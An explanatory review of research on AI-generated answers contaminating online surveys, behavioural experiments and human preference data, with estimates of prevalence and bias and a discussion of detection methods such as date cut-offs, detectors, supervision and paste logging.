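How much AI answers change a study's result depends on their share of all answers and on how much they differ from what the same people would have answered alone. If 5% of answers come from AI, and 80% of those are yes where 40% of the people would have said yes, the overall share of yes answers rises by 2 percentage points (5% of 40). Sehgal and colleagues cite a projection by Westwood and Frederick that AI assistance in 4.4% of responses would inflate one result by 2.3 percentage points. This is a fairly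 extreme case, because the AI answers would have to differ from the human ones by about 52 points.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that the 4.4% figure is probably too high, because Westwood and Frederick don't appear to have first used the usual methods of preventing AI use. They also complain that the questionnaire and analysis are not available to check. One of the five critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their complaint about the missing materials is still fair.

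AI answers can hide a real effect in an experiment if they don't respond to the treatment. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) examined keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants and concluded that about 9% had probably used AI or had other outside help. In their simulations, this level of assistance reduced effects by 10% and increased the number of participants needed by up to 30%. According to Sehgal and colleagues, 10% assistance would shrink an effect of 0.40 standard deviations to 0.36, as we would expect if a tenth of the participants showed no effect. At the 1% they observed in chat histories, the same arithmetic gives 0.396, a difference that few studies could detect.

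AI answers can also distort averages. The participants Asher and colleagues flagged scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. If 9% of a sample scored 1.5 standard deviations higher, the average would rise by about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to matter in a study comparing online participants with another group.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured such a distortion in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They looked for signs that software had filled in a survey, such as typing uniformly or following instructions that people can't see. On MTurk, 41% of respondents failed at least one of the five best tests, compared with 6% on Prolific and 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. Respondents also rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, averaging 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person. Excluding respondents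 who failed a test lowered the MTurk average to 1.22, which closed about three-quarters of the gap.

This may overstate the effect on other questions, since AI users and other people probably disagree more about the ethics of using AI than about most topics. Some of those who failed may also have pasted in their answers and sincerely seen nothing wrong with it. Removing them would increase the share of human-written text but make the sample's opinions less representative.

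Checks on writing style don't protect the human preference data that companies use to train chatbots, because a choice between two answers contains no prose. Sehgal and colleagues found that 52.6% of AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for open-ended questions doesn't cover. Among written answers, the ones that Xu and Malkin suspected of coming from AI were more polished and detailed than the rest, typically covered four themes instead of one, and were more alike. A company that keeps only the most thorough answers could therefore end up with a higher share of AI text and a narrower range of views.

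### Dates, detectors and supervision

The simplest alternative to disclosures is to use only text from before a cut-off date. Visokay and colleagues estimate that almost no web pages contained AI text before 2022, compared with about 24% in August 2026. They use the early pages as a human baseline for measuring their detectors' false positives. Anyone who needs human prose can use the same archives without relying on authors' honesty. The early text contains no later events, vocabulary or writers, and this limitation grows every year. The cut-off must apply to the date of the archived copy, because a page first published in 2015 may since have been rewritten with AI.

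Detectors can be used on recent text, but their errors differ between groups. Visokay and colleagues tested one that caught only 15% of AI text in languages other than English, so they used it only on English pages. They could correct their overall estimates for such errors, but the correction doesn't identify which pages are mislabelled. A company that used the same detector to clean a multilingual dataset would miss most of the AI text that isn't in English.

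Some researchers don't separate human text from AI text. Kang and colleagues describe their "natural" data as unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Any AI text on those pages counted as natural in their comparison.

Researchers can supervise people while they give judgments or answer surveys. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, considers supervised studies and those that verify participants' identities less vulnerable to AI contamination than other online research. Zhang and colleagues had research assistants collect 211 responses in person, which also gave them a baseline for judging the online platforms. Where supervision is too expensive, a university's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends recording whether participants type or paste, without storing anything sensitive. Only blocking paste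 is less effective. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on MTurk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

Companies that hire the same annotators repeatedly can also check the annotators themselves instead of single answers. In the chat histories Sehgal and colleagues examined, leaving out the 21 workers with the most assisted submissions would have reduced the assisted share from 1.0% to 0.4%. A company would have to identify such workers from their activity across many tasks, because few are likely to admit using AI when asked.
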